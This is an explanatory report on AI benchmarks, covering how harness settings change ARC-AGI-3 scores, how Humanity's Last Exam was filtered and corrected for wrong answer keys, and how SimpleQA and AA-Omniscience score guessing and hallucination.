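ARC Prize knew by then that a model could score far higher on some games with a different harness. It had sponsored a team at Duke University, whose harness let a model write Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. The team developed the harness mainly on three public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on the whole public set. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the Duke harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, the model scored 0% either way.

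The foundation concluded that models can read the grids well enough, and that a harness built for known games doesn't carry over to new ones. The result on tr87 supports the first conclusion but fits badly with the second, because tr87 was not one of the three games used in development. And bp35 may simply be hard, since few people finished it.

Other teams soon reached almost 100% on the public games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reports 99% with two Claude models. In its harness, the model writes a game's rules as a program, checks the program against what happens in the game, and uses it to plan. If the first model scored below 80% on a game, the second one tried it and the better result counted, which inflates the total. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its own agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score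 from 30% to 100%. But the 30% matches ARC Prize's score for that model on the harder semi-private games, so the difference probably overstates what the system added. ARC Prize gives no weight to public scores, and has published a program that gets 100% by replaying human moves.

A simpler change led ARC Prize to revise its official testing. In July OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness. The model reasons privately before each move, and the harness discarded this reasoning after the move. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn.

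The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about 40 past frames, while the sixth level of one public game takes around 50 moves. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. With both on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

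Chollet accepted the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he still ruled out harnesses custom-made for the benchmark, but considered general settings fair if every user of a model's programming interface can switch them on. (The claim in that headline compares a public score of 38.3% with a semi-private one of 30.2%, so it doesn't establish which model was better.)

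ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward the notes a model chooses to keep. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories, using features the model's developer built for the purpose. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the first pair of scores, from September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100% in November.

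| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | July | 87.2% | 0.3% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 97.5% | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 98.5% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 98.5% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
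| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 98.5% | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's results page is easy to misread because it lists only one ARC-AGI-3 score for each model and doesn't name the harness. The July scores predate the adapter, while the scores shown for the four later models were obtained with it. This makes the jump from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 look larger than it was under equal conditions. The choice of harness also changes which model is ahead. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness and trails it by about two with the adapter.

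### Which number measures the model?

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score and calls the benchmark saturated. Many reports compare this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different tests, and that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. It also argues that the 99.9% came from an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model.

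ARC Prize defends the standard harness on similar grounds. Every model plays under the same conditions and has to decide for itself what to remember. The foundation believes that a future general intelligence should manage this without help. It also worries that a harness can contain a good deal of its designers' intelligence, which then counts towards the model's score.

Contest entries show why that worry is reasonable. Tufa Labs won the first-stage prize in ARC Prize's 2026 contest with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python, much as in the Duke harness. Tufa Labs later won the whole ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra gets with the standard harness, though on a different set of hidden games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard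 with an open model on a single graphics processor. The system stores confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, and Frieder attributes the result to many such choices together. The engineering is impressive, but the scores don't show that the small models are as capable in general as GPT-6.2 Astra.

The provider adapter is different because it contains no strategy for the games. OpenAI argues that its models learn during training to build on their earlier reasoning and do so in its products, so deleting that reasoning after every move puts them in a situation they were not trained for. On this view, the standard harness suits some models better than others, even though it is the same for all of them.

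The adapter seems fairer than the standard harness for comparing models with people. Human testers had no code interpreter or notepad, but they could remember their earlier moves. The standard score is still useful because it shows how well a model copes when it has to keep its own notes, and it allows comparisons with models from before September. However, it doesn't measure only how well a model learns an unfamiliar game. With reasoning effort set to "none", the lowest setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with the standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. There was little or no hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so most of the difference presumably came from how the adapter handled the history.

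The adapter can't explain the whole advance, though. GPT-5.6 Sol used much the same settings in July and scored only 38.3% on the easier public games. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the harder ones. The models improved a great deal under either set-up.

### High puzzle scores, low game scores

The July results suggest that ARC-AGI-1 is not a general measure of fluid ability, because models that did well on its static puzzles did much worse on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Grok 4.5 scored 87.2% on the puzzles and 0.3% on the games. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 97.5% on the puzzles, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the games and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

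Some of this gap comes from memory, since a static puzzle fits in one prompt and a game can run to hundreds of moves. But GPT-5.6 Sol's game score remained far below its puzzle score even when its reasoning was retained. The model may have been unable to explore and find goals, which the puzzles don't require. Practice on ARC-style puzzles may also have inflated its ARC-AGI-1 score. The two scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, and both may be right. The gap appeared again in November, when Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, with a harness that the results page doesn't name.

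### Better than people, but not AGI

With the provider adapter and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. This efficiency surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even when they eventually won. ARC Prize found that Astra kept compact notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next.

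The baseline is demanding because it leaves out people who failed the level, so beating it means beating a typical successful player. But the comparison also favours Astra, because participants earned their bonus for finishing games and got nothing extra for saving moves. Trying something out takes a person a second or two, while a model can think at length first, and the score excludes the cost of thinking. Astra's run with the adapter at high effort cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

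An action count fits Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning better than the percentage of puzzles solved did, because it measures how much experience a player needed within the game. It still leaves out earlier experience, such as training on invented games.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not claim that the model is AGI. It had already said at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. Its reasons are that the games have a fixed format and a narrow scope, that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and that every level has a definite end. Problems outside the test are often messier, and people may not agree on when they have been solved.

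The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes a similar view in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He thinks the result is probably an advance and welcomes the model's symbolic notes, but considers the key unknown to be how robust this ability is. He expects many failures on open-ended tasks and the best performance where a computer can check the answer. ARC Prize is working on a successor, ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal reports is due in early 2027 and will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

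## Humanity's Last Exam and its predecessors: expert questions with known answers

Exam benchmarks reward learned knowledge, which ARC's designers tried to keep from helping. A model answers questions from fields such as law, medicine and physics, and is scored against an answer key. MMLU was the standard test of this kind from 2020 until leading models answered nearly every question correctly. GPQA followed in 2023 with harder science questions. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), released in 2025, includes only questions that the best models of the time got wrong.

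### From textbook questions to the research frontier

MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has nearly 16,000 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who released it in 2020, reported 43.9% for the largest version of GPT-3 and estimated that specialists would score about 90%. According to *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), students helped collect the questions from freely available online sources. This made the test broad and cheap to build, but the same questions could appear in models' training data.

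David Rein and colleagues designed GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) to resist web search. People who had or were working towards a PhD wrote its 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Highly educated people from other fields scored 34%, despite having web access and spending over half an hour per question on average. This gap is good evidence of validity, because the questions separate people who know a field from able people who don't. GPT-4 scored 39%. In November 2025, Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that specialists answered correctly and most non-specialists did not.

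The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released HLE in January 2025. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which they published with the question writers, describes 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects. Mathematics makes up 41% of them, and about 14% include an image. About 24% are multiple-choice, with at least five options. The rest ask for a short answer, which a language model checks against the answer key. The organisers keep another set of questions private to check whether developers have fitted their models to the public set.

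At launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%. GPT-5 reached 25.3% later in 2025. In February 2026, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues) reported 40.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 39.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the questions without images. Tools add several points. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% without tools and 45.8% with web search and code execution.

| Benchmark | Questions | Format | Early model scores | Later model scores |
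|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (2020) | nearly 16,000 | four options | GPT-3: 43.9% | above 90% for leading models |
| GPQA (2023) | 448 | four options | GPT-4: 39% | Gemini 3 Pro: 91.9% (Diamond subset, November 2025) |
| HLE (2025) | 2,500 | 76% short answer, 24% multiple-choice | GPT-4o: 2.7%; o1: 8.0% | Gemini 3 Pro: 40.4% (text only, February 2026) |

These results predate the GPT-6 and Claude Fable models, which probably score higher. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on a version called HLE-Diamond.

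### How HLE's organisers chose the questions

Nearly 1,000 people, most of them professors, researchers or graduate degree holders, contributed questions. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Each question had to be original and hard to look up, with one short, definite answer and a written solution.

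Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam first had to try each question on leading models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more OpenAI models if the question had no images. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

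Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews. This left about 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set. The reviewers mainly checked that questions followed the guidelines. The instructions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did not require them to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

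After the release, the organisers invited the public to report errors. They also looked for questions that a model answered correctly with a search tool but not without one, inspected each by hand, and removed those that were easy to find on the web. Scores were similar before and after this clean-up.

### What the filter does to the scores

The first scores were low partly because of how the exam was designed. The organisers had thrown out most of the questions GPT-4o could answer, so its score of 2.7% doesn't mean that it had 2.7% of an expert's knowledge. Around four in five attempts failed this filter, and without it the same contributors' questions would have produced a much higher score.

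Scores can then rise even if models do not improve. Models answer inconsistently, so a question can pass the filter because a model happened to get it wrong once. For example, a model might always get 500 of 1,000 questions right, get another 300 right half the time, and never get the last 200 right. After one attempt at each, the filter keeps about 150 of the 300 it sometimes gets right and all of the 200 it never does. The model scored zero on these 350 questions, but the same model would get about 75 of them right, or 21%, on a second attempt.

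Statisticians call this regression to the mean. HLE's filter used several models, so fewer questions survived by luck, but the organisers still warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. A newer model may gain a little more because the filter kept questions that its models found hard, and an equally able model with different weak spots would find some of them easier. This advantage seems to have been small, since DeepSeek R1, which was broadly comparable with o1 but not part of the filter, scored only 8.5% on the text-only questions. Neither effect comes close to explaining a rise from 8% to 40%.

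The filter also changes what the exam covers. Language models learn from text, so one reliable way to write a question they get wrong is to ask about something few people have written about. The guidelines allowed trivia and local customs as well as graduate-level problems. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, criticised a question that asked what the rarest noble gas on Earth was in 2002. The answer key gives oganesson, an element of which scientists have made only a handful of atoms. It may not be a gas, and reference works from 2002 did not count it as part of the Earth's matter, so a chemist who knew all this could still be marked wrong.

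Questions with wrong answer keys are especially likely to pass the filter, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and that nearly all of these defeated the models. They would account for about 3,500 of the 13,000 surviving questions, or 27%. A modest error rate among submissions can therefore become a large one among the survivors. Reviewers were then responsible for removing the errors, but they did not have to check the full solution.

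### Where a right answer can come from

Some HLE questions depend almost entirely on recalling a fact. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Someone who has not read about the anatomy is unlikely to deduce the answer but might guess it, because it must be a small whole number.

Other questions require several steps of reasoning. In one of the published computer science questions, a graph (a set of points joined by lines) has two tokens on the ends of one line. At each step, a random process picks one token and moves it to a random neighbour of the other token, which may be the point it is already on. The question asks for which class of graphs every arrangement of the tokens eventually becomes equally likely. Each move is as likely as its reverse, so once all arrangements are equally likely, they stay that way on any graph. The process must also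 be able to get from every arrangement to every other. It can't do this if the graph is in separate pieces. It also can't if the points form two groups with lines only between the groups, because each token then stays in its own group. The right option is therefore connected graphs that do not split in this way. A solver needs some knowledge of probability and graph theory, but not of this particular problem.

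Search can replace expertise on some HLE questions. One question gives the letters of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone and asks for a translation. A specialist in ancient Semitic languages can read the inscription, while a model with web access can look for a published translation. HLE scores with tools therefore partly measure how well a model finds and judges sources.

The wording of multiple-choice questions can give away part of the answer. One question is about what adult snakeflies, a kind of predatory insect, have been seen eating. The options are nectar, fungus, three foods with names associated with New Zealand, and two combinations that include those foods. Snakeflies don't live in New Zealand, so a test-taker who knows this can rule out five of the seven options without knowing anything about what snakeflies eat. The question writer reasoned this way. FutureHouse's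 reviewers found no good evidence for the official answer, nectar.

Contamination can make any of these questions a test of memory. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, a Stanford student project by Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, reprints a philosophy question about which conditions of an impossibility theorem by Gustaf Arrhenius are violated by a certain theory of the value of populations. A philosopher would recall the conditions and test the theory against each, but a model that had trained on HLE's public file would only need to remember the answer. For this reason, the organisers separately list scores from models released after HLE. Publication did not raise every score, though. Claude 4 Sonnet came out four months after HLE and got only 7.8%.

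There is some evidence that reasoning matters across the exam as a whole. The organisers grouped answers from six reasoning models by length, including the intermediate steps. Accuracy rose steadily with length up to about 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then fell. Recalling a fact shouldn't usually take thousands of words, which suggests that the longer answers involved reasoning. But the models chose how much to write, and they may write most when they are stuck, so the pattern does not show how much extra reasoning would help on any one question.

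### Wrong answers in the key

Even MMLU, which had no such filter, contains many errors. For MMLU-Redux, described in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, reviewers checked 100 random questions by hand in each of the 57 subjects. Some errors were copying mistakes, such as an answer key that lists C where the original source has B. Other questions lacked information needed to answer them. The paper estimates that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error, and reports errors in 57% of its virology sample. These error rates matter most for high scores. If a model scores 92%, errors in the exam may account for most of the eight points it lost.

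FutureHouse audited HLE's chemistry and biology questions in July 2025. Its literature-search agent and independent experts checked the official answers to 321 text-only questions against published research (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). The research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The verdict on the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

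HLE's organisers responded by reviewing the biology, chemistry and health questions themselves, and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Much of the difference between this and the 30% figure comes from how errors are counted. When the organisers counted every question that any reviewer objected to, their figure rose to 25%. They argue that one reviewer may miss a decisive older paper, and that some questions draw on a contributor's own laboratory experience, which a literature search won't find. This is a fair objection to the 30% figure, but it is hard to reconcile with the requirement that answers be easy to verify. The organisers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set, based on audits in which students at leading US universities worked through samples of 200 questions.

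*HLE-Verified*, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a corrected version of the full exam. Experts checked each question and answer, with help from several models that made eight attempts each. They accepted 668 items unchanged and repaired 1,143. They could not settle the other 689, often because the question left out an assumption or needed expertise the team lacked. Many of the repairs changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect scoring, so they don't show that nearly half the answers were wrong.

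The published scores allow an estimate of how many repairs affected scoring. Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.9 percentage points on items with a changed question or answer, and 7.8 points on the whole text-only set. If its results on the other items stayed the same, the changed items make up 7.8/29.9, or 26%, of the set. The figures for four of the other six models also give 26%. Some of these changes fixed unclear notation, so the share of wrong answers is below 26%.

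One repaired question describes a language model that drafts text and another that decides how much of it to accept, and asks for the expected acceptance rate when both are the same model. The original answer key gave a rate below 1, because computer chips can introduce tiny differences between the two calculations. In theory the rate is exactly 1. Alibaba's corrected version uses that answer, which the original key marked wrong.

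| Model | Original HLE | Corrected HLE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% |

The corrections raised every score but did not reverse the order of any two models. The gains may be slightly too large, because reviewers found errors partly by looking at where models' answers differed from the answer key, and could consult models' suggestions when fixing them. Both steps could favour answers that models tend to give.

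Wrong answer keys also distort HLE's second measure, calibration error. This is the gap between the confidence a model reports in its answers and how often it is right. When HLE launched, GPT-4o's calibration error was 89%. But if the key is wrong, a confident correct answer is counted as overconfident. GPT-5.2's calibration error was 45% on the original exam and 36% on the corrected one.

Errors in the answer key limit meaningful scores on this exam too. If about 15% of the answers are wrong, a model that knew everything would score about 85%. A score well above that would be suspicious, because the model would have to reproduce some of the wrong answers. The organisers plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for when models approach this limit.

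Checking thousands of expert questions by hand is expensive, so *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) presents a way to decide which to check first. The method is meant to find wrong answer keys, faulty marking, ambiguity, and questions that measure an unintended skill. On a sound test, models that get one question right should be more likely to get the others right. Suppose the correct answer to a question is B but the key says C. Strong models choose B and are marked wrong, while weaker models sometimes guess C and are marked right. Models marked right on this question are then no longer more likely to get the others right.

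For each pair of questions, the method finds the never-decreasing curve that best predicts the results on one from the results on the other. It calculates how much of the variation this curve explains and gives that value a sign to show the direction of the relationship. It then averages the signed values for each question, and human reviewers check the questions with the lowest averages first. In tests on GSM8K, MMLU, a set of high-school mathematics questions and two exams taken by people, the method was consistently among the best at ranking known bad questions ahead of good ones.

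The method doesn't show what is wrong with a question. It also assumes that one ability dominates the test, so a good question about an unrelated skill may look faulty. And it works only if some models succeed where others fail, which is a problem for HLE's hardest questions.

### Do HLE's subjects measure separate abilities?

HLE's organisers sort its questions into eight subject areas, such as mathematics, chemistry and engineering, and publish scores for each. The student project by Sharma and colleagues tested whether the data support treating a model's higher chemistry score than its rival's as a sign of particular talent for chemistry. They gave HLE's 513 text-only multiple-choice questions to 37 models and kept the 29 that had answered nearly all of them. All 29 failed the same 85 questions, so these could not distinguish between the models. The students fitted an item response model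 to the other 428, with a difficulty and a discrimination value for each question.

They concluded that the subjects do not behave as separate abilities and that one general reasoning factor underlies the answers. Their main result is an omega of 0.998, which they interpret as the share of common variation that comes from the general factor. This is much weaker evidence than it looks, because they calculated omega from a model that already assumed a single factor, and the formula gives high values for any test this long. Even if the factor explained only 9% of the variation in each question, 428 questions would give an omega of about 0.98.

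The other results are more informative. If subjects mattered, questions from the same subject should produce similar patterns of success across the models. The students reduced these patterns to their three main dimensions and found that subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variation, little more than the 1.6% or so that randomly assigned labels would explain on average. In the four largest subjects, models' estimated ability in each subject also correlated with their estimated overall ability at 0.81 to 0.87. These figures are inflated because the overall estimate includes each subject's own questions.

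This is a reason not to read much into differences between subject scores, but it doesn't show that chemistry and mathematics are the same ability. The sample ran from small open models to Claude Opus 4.7, and such large differences in overall strength can hide smaller differences between subjects. The average question had a success rate of only 17%, so many of the right answers may have been guesses. The students also excluded eight models, many of them reasoning models, because of missing answers. Their results don't cover the short-answer questions that make up most of HLE.

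They also found that the multiple-choice questions measured ability most precisely for models near the middle of the group and much less precisely for those near the top. HLE's makers built it to test the strongest models, but by 2026 these questions were better at separating average ones.

### What the exams are good for

Despite these faults, exams have practical advantages. Once the questions exist, a developer can run all 2,500 automatically, and others can repeat the test and get nearly the same marks. Judging essays or research projects takes expert time, and the judges may disagree. Expert knowledge is also worth measuring because people ask models about medicine, law and engineering. GPQA's human results show that exam questions can detect such knowledge, and the corrected HLE suggests that errors in the answer key affect models' scores more than their ranking.

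*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the HLE organisers' paper, says that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions with verifiable answers, but would not by itself suggest general intelligence or the ability to do research independently. Researchers have to decide which questions are worth asking, and often work on problems whose answers nobody knows.

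Success on hard questions doesn't guarantee success on easy ones either. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related versions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and most HLE questions have no image. Developers need to test such simple skills separately in a model, even though university examiners can safely assume that a doctoral student has them.

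## AA-Omniscience: recalling facts, and admitting ignorance

Questions on Humanity's Last Exam may require recall, reasoning or both, so the score doesn't measure how many facts a model has stored. Other benchmarks test only the recall of short facts. One is AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025. Models answer without tools and lose a point for every wrong answer, so their scores depend on how many facts they can recall and how readily they guess.

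### SimpleQA and the problem of guessing

OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024), an earlier test of this kind, has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), one person wrote each question and its answer, and a second person answered it independently. The question stayed only if the two answers agreed and at least one of four responses from OpenAI's own models was wrong. After a third person had answered 1,000 of the questions, the team estimated that about 3% were faulty, a far smaller share than in Humanity's Last Exam.

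A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. These are some of the 2024 results, in percent, with a last column that subtracts wrong answers from right ones:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | F-score | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 | −7.2 |
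| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 8.2 | −14.5 |

GPT-4o's share of correct answers was nine percentage points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but it hardly ever declined to answer. If each wrong answer cancels a right one, GPT-4o drops to last place, behind a model that answered only one question in twenty correctly.

The F-score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly, but it still rewards a good deal of guessing. It equals 2 × right answers / (all questions + questions attempted), so a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. For GPT-4o, a 20% chance was enough. Wei and colleagues describe an alternative that avoids this problem, in which a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses p points. A guess then raises the expected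 score only if its chance of being right exceeds p/(1 + p), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed the unclear ones. One draft asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, which has many possible answers, so the revised question asks for the Privy Council case decided in 2020. The team also tested the questions on models from many companies to make sure the set was hard enough. Selecting for difficulty in this way lowers scores, as it did on Humanity's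 Last Exam.

The prompt asks for only the answer and states that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then grades the response. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A response of "25" is partly correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. A response that expresses uncertainty instead of answering counts as not attempted, as does one that admits ignorance but names two candidates.

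Artificial Analysis reports three numbers:

- accuracy = correct / all questions
- index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer or answered only partially.

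Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong | 24 | 5 |
| Declined | 16 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Index | 36 | 45 |
| Hallucination rate | 24/40 = 60% | 5/50 = 10% |

A scores better on accuracy, and B scores better on the other two measures. A answered 84 questions and got 24 wrong, so 29% of its answers were false, even though its hallucination rate is 60%.

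B's lead on the index depends on the size of the penalty. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might subtract only half a point for a wrong answer, in which case A would lead B by 48 to 47.5. The right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong answer does much more harm in a court filing than in a pub quiz.

### Scores in autumn 2026

Only three of the 36 models in the original paper scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate of 81% lowered its score to about −10.

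In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1, which drops questions that were public or had become too easy, adds new ones and corrects faulty ones. The table gives results on this version. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model (effort) | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
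| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 67 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | between 65% and 77% | 59% | between 14% and 21% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2% | 46 |

The figures for Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and those for Fable 5.2 come from the company's results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Where the company gives only two of the three measures, the third is calculated using the formulas. Artificial Analysis reports GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate and says that only Fable 5.2 is more accurate, so GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy is between those of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

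Carbon gets fewer questions right than Opus 5.5 but has a higher index, like Model B in the example. Fable 5.2 often guesses when it doesn't know the answer, but it still leads because it knows most of the answers. Its hallucination rate covers only the 21% of questions it didn't get right, while Argon's covers the 52% that Argon didn't get right, so the two rates are based on different sets of questions.

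A larger penalty for wrong answers would change the order. With a penalty of 9, Argon would score about 29 and Fable 5.2 about −29. That comparison is somewhat unfair to Fable 5.2, which might decline more often if the prompt stated the larger penalty.

Hallucination rates from different sources are even harder to compare. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis put the same model's rate at about 50%. The two companies must have been measuring different things.

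Even on AA-Omniscience, the rate can depend heavily on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon's rate was 15% on the older question set and 4% on the new one, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed (51% and 50%). Faulty questions in the older set may explain part of Argon's drop, because when a model seldom guesses, right answers marked wrong make up a larger share of its recorded errors.

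### Memory grows with size

A model can't work out who won an award in 2010 by reasoning. It must have stored the name in its parameters, so a model with more parameters should recall more facts. As expected, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of SimpleQA questions correctly, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini answered 8.6%. The small reasoning model o1-mini got 8.1%, so extra reasoning did not make up for the missing facts.

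Among models whose parameters are openly available, Jackson and colleagues found a clear tendency for larger models to be more accurate. But larger models did not reliably have lower hallucination rates. Some small models, including NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano with 9 billion parameters, had a higher index than larger ones.

General capability seems to depend less on model size than recall does. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison noted that Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, scored within a point of models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters on Artificial Analysis's overall index, which combines many benchmarks. Small models have presumably become better at reasoning and using tools, which require fewer parameters than storing millions of separate facts.

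The original paper compared AA-Omniscience scores with this overall index, which did not yet include them. The openly available gpt-oss-120b did well on the overall index but got about as few AA-Omniscience questions right as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which scored 16%. Llama 3.1 405B, an older and much larger model, had one of the better AA-Omniscience scores despite ranking below the leading models on general tasks. The two scores also moved in opposite directions between Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the later Gemini 4 Argon. The overall index rose from 30 to 53, while accuracy on the older AA-Omniscience questions fell from 55% to 50%.

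However, Argon may not have stored fewer facts. Accuracy gives no credit for an answer that a model half remembers and withholds, so it understates what a cautious model knows. Among the strongest models, those with higher general capability do also recall more facts. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 ranked first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on both the overall index and AA-Omniscience accuracy. The two rankings agree partly because AA-Omniscience now makes up 15% of the overall index.

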